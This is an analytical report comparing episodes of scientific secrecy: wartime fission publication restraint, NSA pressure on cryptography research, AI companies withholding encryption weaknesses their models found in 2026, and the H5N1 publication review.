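The war was the biggest change. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan and Abelson worked, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Scientists in three countries had already stopped publishing without a committee like Breit's. But Breit's procedure probably mattered too, because McMillan and Abelson's letter showed that war in Europe was not enough to stop American physicists from publishing.

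Fewer people had to agree in 1940 than in 1939. France was falling to the Germans, members of the Paris group were escaping to England, and British scientists were already silent, so Breit needed only the Americans. He also didn't have to persuade every laboratory, because nearly all important American physics papers went through John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. Tate had also joined the 1939 plan, but he could not stop a French group from publishing in *Nature*.

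Breit also had the advantage of writing to editors as a member of an established scientific body, although at first he acted on his own initiative. Szilard had no job or home in 1939, and his letters looked like a personal venture.

Finally, Breit offered authors credit for their withheld papers. He told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This improved on the 1939 plan, which had also protected priority. Authors lost readers for some years, with no fixed end date, but kept their claim to the discovery. At least some of the withheld work was published later. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley sent two letters on the discovery of plutonium to the *Physical Review*, and the details appeared after the war, according to Inference (2021). In 1946 the army itself wanted to relax the restrictions,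 and APS News (2024) describes a statement requesting the release of research that scientists had withheld.

### Did the graphite secret mislead Germany?

The best-known claim that this secrecy helped concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs slow neutrons and got 3.0 millibarns, a very low figure. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result, but he kept it secret after Pegram asked him to.

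In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen obtained a figure of 7.5, plus or minus 1. A colleague had calculated that a chain reaction would be impossible above 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work with natural uranium, and the German programme concentrated on heavy water, a rare form of water, but never obtained enough of it. Weart argued that publishing the American figure could have redirected the German programme and might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

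Later research makes this unlikely. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, found that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had traced Bothe's error to boron in the graphite, a strong neutron absorber that Bothe's method had failed to detect. Hanle told the army's weapons office, which knew that purer carbon might work. The office chose heavy water because purifying graphite seemed too expensive and a factory in occupied Norway could produce heavy water more cheaply. According to Walker, the story of Bothe's consequential mistake came from Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German programme, after the war.

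*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) adds that Germany was very short of coke, the raw material for graphite, because its steel industry needed it. American graphite was not pure enough at first either. In the winter of 1941–42, physicists learned that a company in Pennsylvania had found unusually pure petroleum coke. In May 1942, a test of graphite made from this coke showed that each fission could cause 0.995 further ones, just below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining reaction. Fermi's team achieved a self-sustaining reaction that December with still purer material.

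The secret figure was also less reliable than it seemed. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* concludes that Fermi almost certainly got 3.0 because of errors in his experiment. A repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9. Heisenberg had already assumed 3.0 in his reports of 1939–40. Publishing the American measurement might have made the Germans look for impurities sooner, but they would still have lacked the coke.

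Rivals discovered some of the other secrets themselves. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out that a reactor would produce material for a bomb, which was the main point of Turner's withheld paper. According to *An Early History of Heavy Water*, two Soviet scientists named carbon in October 1939 as one of only two feasible moderators, although Weart writes that Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider it.

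There is better evidence that openly published work helped a rival. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, wondered whether to publish a paper on how to calculate the amount of uranium needed for an explosion, then did so. Two Soviet physicists used it to estimate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms, according to the historian David Holloway in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). The German invasion in June 1941 interrupted their work, so the estimate did not lead quickly to a Soviet bomb.

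### How silence alerted the Soviet Union

In 1940, the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak showed that uranium sometimes undergoes fission without any neutrons from outside. While serving in the air force, Flerov visited a university library near the front to see how foreign colleagues had reacted to the discovery. He found no reaction, and everyone he knew to be working on fission had stopped appearing in the journals. He concluded, correctly, that Western scientists were working on fission in secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own uranium project.

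The scarcity of fission papers was a clue to secrecy, but many physicists had moved to other war research, such as radar, and would have stopped publishing on fission anyway. Smyth writes that their move soon reduced the papers sent to Breit's committee almost to nothing. The censorship was public knowledge. A wartime item in TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it appeared monthly instead of twice a month.

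Flerov's letter probably had less effect than its fame suggests. Igor Golovin, who took part in the Soviet project, thought it "may have played some role", according to Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990). In October 1941 a Soviet spy obtained a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible, but Moscow did nothing with it for months. German troops were close to the city, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work on a bomb. The letter may have strengthened the case, but the Soviet leadership had much more specific information from its spies.

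Scientists who withhold research reveal less if they keep publishing harmless work on the same subject. Breit's committee approved some papers it considered harmless, but too few for the field to look normal to a specialist. Similarly, if an AI company has published regularly on a training method and suddenly stops, its competitors may guess that the method works.

### From voluntary secrecy to law

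Wellerstein told Grace that secrecy developed in stages. Individuals censored themselves first, and then journals censored papers across the field. A civilian government agency took over the research and its secrets from mid-1940, and the army followed in 1942 and 1943. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (2021), a Physics Today review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, describes how the scientists' scheme quickly gave way to the strict rules of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Wellerstein's *Knowledge and the Bomb* (2010) reports that most participants expected secrecy to end soon after the war. If it had, the physicists' withholding would have been a long delay in publication rather than a switch to secrecy.

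In August 1945, days after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the government published the Smyth Report, an account of the bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report explained the basic science and the administrative history but left out how to construct a bomb and most of the industrial methods. People who had worked on the project could discuss what was in the report but had to keep quiet about the rest. The New York Review of Books (1995) notes that Soviet scientists used the report to choose between possible approaches, although they had far more detailed information from the spy Klaus Fuchs.

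The boundary was hard to enforce on people outside the project. In the autumn of 1945, William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania set out to learn how the bomb worked and publish what they found. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Physics Today, 2012), they started from the Smyth Report and worked out more for themselves, and the War Department objected.

Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that full scientific secrecy was impossible without changing much of American life. He argued that the real secret was in the details of the bomb and the factories. Keeping the science secret, he said, would also hide it from most American scientists, and Soviet spies would probably get it anyway. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange scientific knowledge as a step toward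 international control of the bomb.

Congress chose much broader secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a legal category called restricted data, which covered information on making atomic weapons, producing their materials and using those materials for power. Scientists had been able to publish a paper unless Breit's committee decided to withhold it, but the Act made this information secret by default, whoever had produced it, until the commission decided that it could safely be released.

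### Which signs were visible a year ahead

In June 1939 an outsider could have seen that fission was dangerous and that war was likely. Newspapers had discussed uranium explosions for months. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* quotes a *New York Times* headline from April, "Vision Earth Rocked by Isotope Blast". The cables to Paris, the held papers and the editor's willingness to help were the best evidence that physicists might stop publishing, but they were private, and people who knew about them also knew that the plan had failed. A good forecast would have given secrecy a low probability while peace lasted and a high probability in any country that went to war.

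The 1946 law was harder to predict in August 1945, even though the government already controlled the information. In October, Truman asked Congress to act quickly because he thought the bomb was too dangerous for ordinary rules. But the people who had run wartime secrecy expected most of it to end, and former project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". A forecaster who relied on these insiders would have expected far more openness than Congress allowed.

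### How far AI resembles fission research

Agreement is harder when more groups can make the same discovery. In 1939 two groups were enough to make an agreement fail, and AI has several frontier developers in the United States and more companies close behind them in China. Anthropic and OpenAI's silence about their encryption findings will protect the affected systems only until another developer finds the weaknesses and publishes or uses them. AI also has no equivalent of Tate's office, because a company can put a paper on its own website within minutes.

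Joliot-Curie's group in France hoped that publishing first would help it raise money for nuclear power, whereas AI companies already have a commercial reason to withhold their best training methods and need no agreement to do so. An agreement like Breit's would matter more for research that is dangerous but has little commercial value.

Government funding came too late to explain why the physicists stopped publishing. By the time Breit's committee started work, the army and navy had provided only $6,000 for uranium research. Government funding mattered later, when the Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion and employed many of the people who might otherwise have published. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a government cannot rely on funding to control what they publish.

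Both fields depend on scarce physical resources. Knowing how a bomb worked was of little use without uranium and enormous factories. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium, and in December General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The advantage did not last, because Soviet geologists found large deposits in East Germany, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the Soviet programme. In AI the scarce resource is advanced chips, but published research can do more to make up for a shortage of chips than it could for a shortage of uranium. A more efficient training method lets a competitor build a stronger model with the chips it already has, so AI developers that want to keep others behind have reason to protect their methods even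 when chips are scarce.

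## Pressure from governments: cryptography, 1975 to 2026

In 1940 American physicists let a committee hold back their papers. Four decades later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, sought a similar arrangement with researchers in cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. This effort had little effect, and cryptography became an open academic subject. The agency had more success with AI companies in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government on which of their cryptographic findings to disclose. Unnamed sources say that both companies and Google also paused research at the NSA's request.

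### The discoveries that GCHQ kept secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a different, secret key for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in November 1973. Two months later another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

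In a small example of such a system, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and publishes their product, 55, along with a second number, 3. To send the message 2, anyone can calculate 2³ and send the result, 8. The recipient raises 8 to the power 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, which is 2. Finding 27 is easy for someone who knows the two primes. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, so that outsiders can't work them out from their product.

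GCHQ made little use of these ideas at the time and told nobody outside the intelligence world. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which set out the same principle and a way to agree on a secret key over a public channel. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks, now known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

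A company, IBM, kept a similar secret. With advice from the NSA, it designed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government proposed for public use in 1975. By 1974 IBM's designers had found a general technique for attacking ciphers and had made the standard resistant to it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the technique secret. Shamir and Eli Biham published it in about 1990, and in 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed that IBM had known about it for 20 years.

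| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Acknowledged by the first finders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of public keys | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 |
| Method now called RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 |
| Agreeing on a key in public | 1974 | 1976 | 1997 |
| IBM's technique for attacking ciphers | 1974 | about 1990 | 1994 |

In all four cases, the people who kept the secret stayed silent for years after others published it. The secrets themselves lasted about three to 16 years. The table omits any secret that nobody has rediscovered, so the typical duration could be longer.

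IBM's case is the closest precedent for the events of 2026, because a company found a way to attack ciphers and withheld it after talking to the government. Keeping the attack secret preserved an American advantage over other countries. But cipher designers elsewhere in the 1980s did not know to defend against it, and several of their designs turned out to be weak.

### Warnings, grants and secrecy orders

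University research threatened the NSA's near monopoly on serious cryptography. Diffie and Hellman also publicly criticised the Data Encryption Standard, arguing that its keys were too short and suspecting that the NSA preferred them that way.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published many of the new cryptography papers. He warned that publishing cryptography research or discussing it at international meetings might break weapons export rules, which covered encryption equipment and technical information about it. Meyer wrote as a private member of the institute, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied that it had prompted the letter.

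The letter made MIT and Stanford more cautious. MIT had promised a copy of the RSA paper to any reader of *Scientific American* who sent a stamped envelope, but it held back thousands of copies for months while lawyers considered the risk. At a conference at Cornell University that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, who thought a tenured professor could better withstand prosecution. Nobody was prosecuted, and in May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

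The NSA also applied pressure through funding. Its officials suggested to the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of university science, that only the NSA had the authority to pay for cryptography research. The foundation found no law giving the NSA that exclusive authority. It kept making grants but let the agency comment on proposals. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman objected because NSA money might bring restrictions on publishing, and the foundation eventually funded the work itself.

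The NSA's strongest legal tool was the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the government had no part in the work. Two orders in April 1978 caused a public controversy. One went to George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. The other went to Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor who, with three partners, had designed a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. Both men faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if they disclosed their inventions.

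Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order in June. Nicolai, who had no university to support him, waited until October. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the order on Davida a bureaucratic error. The law gave the government limited control over science because it applied only to people who sought patents. Davida could have published the same ideas in a journal without risking an order.

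### The voluntary review of 1981

Inman then tried persuasion. In January 1979 he warned in an unusual public speech that open research in cryptography could damage national security by helping foreign governments protect their messages and by revealing weaknesses in American systems. He asked for a dialogue with academics. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members came mainly from universities and scientific societies and included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer.

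The NSA had wanted a law requiring researchers to submit papers. The group's report of February 1981 instead recommended a voluntary trial:

1. The NSA would invite researchers to send it their cryptography papers before publication.
2. It would reply promptly, and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who disagreed could ask for the opinion of a five-member panel, of whom the NSA's director would choose two and the president's science adviser three.
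4. The author and the journal would then decide whether to publish.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that the NSA had not shown that any published paper had done harm, and that even voluntary restraint would slow research that businesses and the public needed to protect their own information.

The numbers are only roughly known and come mostly from the NSA. By the late 1980s, researchers seem to have submitted at most a few hundred papers to the agency, which contested only a handful. Some authors changed or withdrew a paper. The low number of objections could mean either that very little of the research was dangerous or that authors with sensitive results did not submit them.

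The arrangement was fragile. In 1989 the NSA advised Xerox against publishing a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. But someone with a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, who posted it on the internet that July.

### Why cryptography stayed open

There were too many independent cryptographers for the NSA to control what they published. The physicists of 1940 sent nearly all their important papers to one American journal, but cryptographers worked in mathematics, computer science and engineering departments in several countries. They held a large open conference at Santa Barbara in 1981 and another in Europe in 1982, and they soon had an international association. American restrictions could not have stopped Biham and Shamir, who worked in Israel.

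Businesses also wanted strong encryption, whereas the fission researchers of 1940 had no commercial customers. Banks needed encryption for electronic payments in the 1970s, and software companies needed it for internet sales in the 1990s. American firms complained that export limits forced them to sell weak products abroad while foreign competitors sold strong ones.

The third reason was legal. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication in advance. There was also no law that made cryptography secret by default, as a 1946 law had done for atomic information. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence to publish the source code of a cipher he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is protected speech and that the licensing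 scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the full court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

The government won a case in 1996, when a court refused to overturn its decision that Philip Karn, an engineer, could export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. That year, prosecutors dropped a three-year investigation of Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the popular encryption program PGP. The government relaxed most of the export rules in January 2000 under pressure from companies as well as courts, so the court cases only partly explain why the field stayed open.

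These limits apply to orders. They do not prevent an agency from asking a company to keep quiet, or prevent the company from agreeing.

### The lattice papers that Anthropic published

Quantum computers use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break RSA and similar methods. Governments are therefore replacing these methods with post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Some of the new American standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions where certain distances are very hard to calculate. Structured lattices have a repeating pattern that makes them more efficient to use but may also help attackers.

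On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers the results its AI had found about lattices. The company published four papers on 30 November. The cryptographers, who call themselves the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), released their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) the same day. Anthropic also showed the work to the US government before publication, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026).

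The most prominent result was a theoretical quantum attack on some structured lattices. CIRG found that, against the current standards, it would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which were already far from feasible. The result matters mainly for the long term, because if the standards were enlarged in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The group expected others to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten systems in use. Other results in the collection strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

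The two weeks between sharing and publishing worked as a short embargo. The outsiders had time to estimate, with help from AI models, the resources the attack would need, so readers of the papers could also read an independent opinion of them. The papers still caused alarm, and Matishak and Martin describe a backlash from security experts, who pointed out that quantum computers capable of such attacks were still years away.

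### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in current encryption that researchers at each company had found while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement published by Anthropic, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

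The NSA and two other US agencies were the first to tell the public, on 2 December, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. They did not identify the companies or the systems. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for faster change the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

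Many readers wondered whether the agencies meant the lattice papers, which had come out two days earlier. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and about other algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

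Also on 3 December, the Financial Times reported that the findings came from Anthropic and OpenAI. The joint statement confirmed this two days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*), but still did not say which systems were affected.

Allied officials and some of the companies that run the internet knew what was being withheld from the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites. Prince wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" but could not give all the details yet. He advised people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common family of cryptographic methods.

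The NSA's guidance contained similar hints. The agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies rely on. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA did not say that anybody had broken or weakened these methods, and it allowed larger RSA keys as a stopgap. A reader could guess from this which methods worried the agency but could be wrong, since none of them had been approved for those networks in the first place.

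### How officials described the threat

The government's own descriptions were hard to reconcile.

| Who | Description of the threat |
|---|---|
| NSA's separate advice to operators | With quantum computing, a "significant threat" to sensitive information |
| Three US agencies together | Not an "immediate and widespread threat" |
| British prime minister's office | A serious risk, but neither imminent nor pervasive |
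| NCSC's technology chief | "No immediate threat", and unlikely to be usable by criminals |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Not an immediate threat to the public |

The prime minister's view comes from The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). The American agencies gave the weakest reassurance, because denying an "immediate and widespread" threat leaves open one that is immediate for a few important targets, or widespread but some years away. Whitehouse went further and denied any immediate threat. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that security experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

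Most of these statements can be true together, because some information has to stay secret for a long time. Spies can record coded messages today and read them when they have the means. A rule associated with the mathematician Michele Mosca compares three periods:

- x: how long the information must stay secret
- y: how long it will take to replace the encryption
- z: how long it will take somebody to break the old encryption

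If x + y is greater than z, some information will be exposed. Suppose replacing the old system takes five years (y) and an attacker needs 12 years to break it (z). A payment that must stay private for two years (x) is safe, since 2 + 5 is less than 12. A diplomatic message that must stay private for 20 years is not safe, even though nobody can read it today. The NSA's advice was for people with long-term secrets like the diplomatic message, although most of the public worries about short-term ones like the payment.

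The findings presumably made z smaller, but nobody outside a small group knows by how much. One clue is that Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. By contrast, Martin reported that the NCSC kept its deadline for the highest-priority British systems at the end of 2030. After the American warning, however, the NCSC's announcement did call for its migration advice to be treated as urgent.

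### What the NSA asked the companies to do

The consultation so far was about publishing, but reports based on unnamed sources say the government also asked companies to pause the research itself. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the Trump administration had made this request after the companies reported fast progress. It was unclear whether all of them complied. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. He wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

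The New York Times had reported a similar request three days earlier. According to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked both companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

The fullest account is a Reuters report that Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google's work had almost stopped in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to requests for comment, and OpenAI referred reporters to the joint statement.

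If the October date is right, Anthropic published its lattice papers during the pause. The company may have finished that work earlier, or the request may have covered only systems in use. Either way, the government did not stop all of Anthropic's publications on cryptography.

The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules. Under these rules, people in AI companies who did sensitive cryptographic work would need security clearances, the NSA would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. It noted that the government often requires clearances for work on its own projects but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

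A clearance rule would be hard on companies that employ cryptographers from many countries. One source said some foreign researchers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. The companies would have to seek exemptions or give the research to Americans.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime but named no sources, models or companies. If he is right, the agency influences what companies release as well as what they publish about cryptography. An outsider might then mistake a government request for a company's own decision.

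OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast broadcast on 6 December that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. His company had practical reasons to agree. Frontier developers need the government's goodwill on other rules, and they cannot openly sell a way to break other people's encryption. The academics of the 1970s, by contrast, depended on publishing for their careers, and most had no product or contract that the NSA could affect.

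The request needed the cooperation of only three companies to work at the frontier of American AI. That makes the situation more like early 1939, with its two nuclear laboratories, than 1981, with its many cryptographers. The comparison with 1939 is weaker outside the United States. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

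The NSA also has its own interest in secrecy, because it reads foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and unpublished weaknesses help it read them. For at least five years the agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and used it for spying. Hackers stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw, and in May 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain and companies around the world. The public warning of December 2026 came sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, which suggests that the NSA gave protection a lot of weight this time. But a rule giving the NSA the first look at every finding would still let it decide alone to keep some findings secret, without the public hearing of them.

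### Why the rules for software flaws fit badly

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it invoked the usual practice for software flaws, also called coordinated disclosure. The finder gives the maker an agreed period to write a patch, then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives makers 90 days and publishes even if they miss the deadline. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry and prevents a temporary secret from becoming permanent.

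Cryptographers have waited longer to publish flaws that are harder to repair. In early 2017 researchers in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found that a widely used chip generated weak RSA keys. They told its maker, Infineon, in February, announced the problem in October, and presented the full details about two weeks later. Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of national identity cards.

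Manufacturers sometimes ask a court to delay publication. In 2008 the chip company NXP tried to stop Dutch researchers from publishing weaknesses in a public transport card, but a Dutch court refused to block them. In 2013 an English court blocked a paper on the electronic keys of Volkswagen and other cars. The court had set no short deadline, but the researchers published the paper two years later, after the two sides agreed to remove one sentence.

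No single maker could issue a patch for the weaknesses of 2026. If the problem is in the mathematics, the method has to be replaced in browsers, bank machines, satellites, identity cards and many other systems, some of which will keep using the old method for years. A 90-day deadline would therefore expose many people who had no chance to protect themselves, but waiting for everybody to finish could take more than a decade.

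Because messages can be recorded, there is no clear date after which publishing the details of an attack becomes harmless. A software patch protects later use of the program, but new encryption does not protect an old message that somebody has already copied. Details published in 2035 could still help a spy read a message from 2026.

### Delay or switch?

Nobody has announced when the secrecy about the weaknesses will end. Several dates could serve:

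| Event that could end the secrecy | Date | Wait from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI finish replacing their own encryption | first half of 2027 | up to 7 months |
| British deadline for the highest-priority systems | end of 2030 | 4 years |
| US deadline for federal agencies, set in June 2026 | 2035 | about 9 years |
| Old recorded messages lose their value | no fixed date | possibly decades |

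Prince's word "yet" and the companies' consultation on "what to disclose and when" both suggest a delay in disclosure. The joint statement is less clear about whether the companies will eventually publish their methods, which it says they "are not publishing". They could eventually explain the weaknesses but never reveal how they got a model to find them, since the same method might find weaknesses in other systems.

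A decision about one set of findings also differs from a rule for all future ones. If the government dropped its proposals and the companies explained the weaknesses in 2028, the episode would resemble coordinated disclosure with a long delay. But if a permanent rule let the NSA review every significant result on breaking current encryption before publication and hold it indefinitely, that would be a switch to secrecy for any company that had published such research before.

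The reported pause complicates this test, because a company that stops doing research leaves the same gap in its publications as one that withholds its results. If Google published no papers on this subject in 2027, a forecaster could not tell whether it was hiding results, had found nothing or was no longer looking.

### The argument over sharing results

The case for withholding these findings is unusually strong, because defenders need years to replace the affected methods. Even naming the affected method could help other AI developers reproduce the finding, because they would know where to direct their computing power.

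It is much less certain how long secrecy will keep others from finding the weaknesses. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third could too, though the joint statement does not say that both found the same ones. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese AI about 90 days behind American AI. If those estimates are right, a Chinese developer could soon have a model as capable as the ones that found the weaknesses, though it would still have to search in the right place. GCHQ's secrets lasted three to seven years at a time when people had to search without AI.

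Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, treats disclosing discoveries and slowing research as separate questions, though the NSA's requests combine them. She supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). People trust a cipher because many skilled people have openly tried to break it, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country could contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, but cryptographers have commonly made this argument since the 1970s.

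Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. They indirectly disagreed with a pause by arguing that testing models for these abilities before release gives defenders time to act. They were also tightening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

CIRG urged frontier laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Failed attacks are rarely published, but they are evidence that a system is sound, and the more effort behind them, the stronger the evidence.

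Suppose cryptographers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system has a serious weakness. A laboratory then runs a search that would have a 60 per cent chance of finding such a weakness, and finds nothing. The chance that the system is weak falls to about 4 per cent (0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9)). If the search was brief and had only a 10 per cent chance of finding a weakness, the figure falls to about 9 per cent. Nobody can tell which figure applies without knowing how hard the laboratory searched. That information is most useful now, while governments and companies are choosing which new systems to adopt for decades.

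Reporting failed attacks can also reveal successful ones. If a laboratory is known to have tested ten systems and reports that nine resisted, everyone will suspect that it broke the tenth. It could avoid this by reporting only on systems not yet in wide use, where a weakness would do little immediate harm. For systems in use, it could give the full list to a trusted group of outside cryptographers and publish it once replacements are in place. Anthropic's two weeks with the review group showed that outsiders can examine sensitive results before publication. But that group was free to discuss the lattice papers on the day they came out, and nobody has promised outside cryptographers the same freedom to discuss weaknesses in current systems.

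## Review before publication: research on dangerous viruses since 2011

The NSA rarely objected to the papers that cryptographers sent it in the 1980s. In 2011, however, a US government advisory board objected to two papers on influenza and advised the journals to leave out the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. Both papers appeared in full within about six months. The lasting effect was that the government began to restrict which experiments it would fund.

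Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it gains a new or stronger property. The disputed kind makes a virus or other pathogen (an organism that causes disease) more harmful, more contagious or able to infect new species. Researchers usually do this to learn how natural strains might evolve or to help design vaccines.

### The two H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but by 2012 it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists did not know whether it ever could. In 2011 two groups created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The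 US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board could advise the authors and journals but could not stop them from publishing. On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details. NIH said the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the announcement with the other official statements.

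In an article the next month, the board's members wrote that their unanimous advice was unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that a person, organisation or government could use the details to start a pandemic. They compared the moment to the physicists' situation in the 1940s and to the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA.

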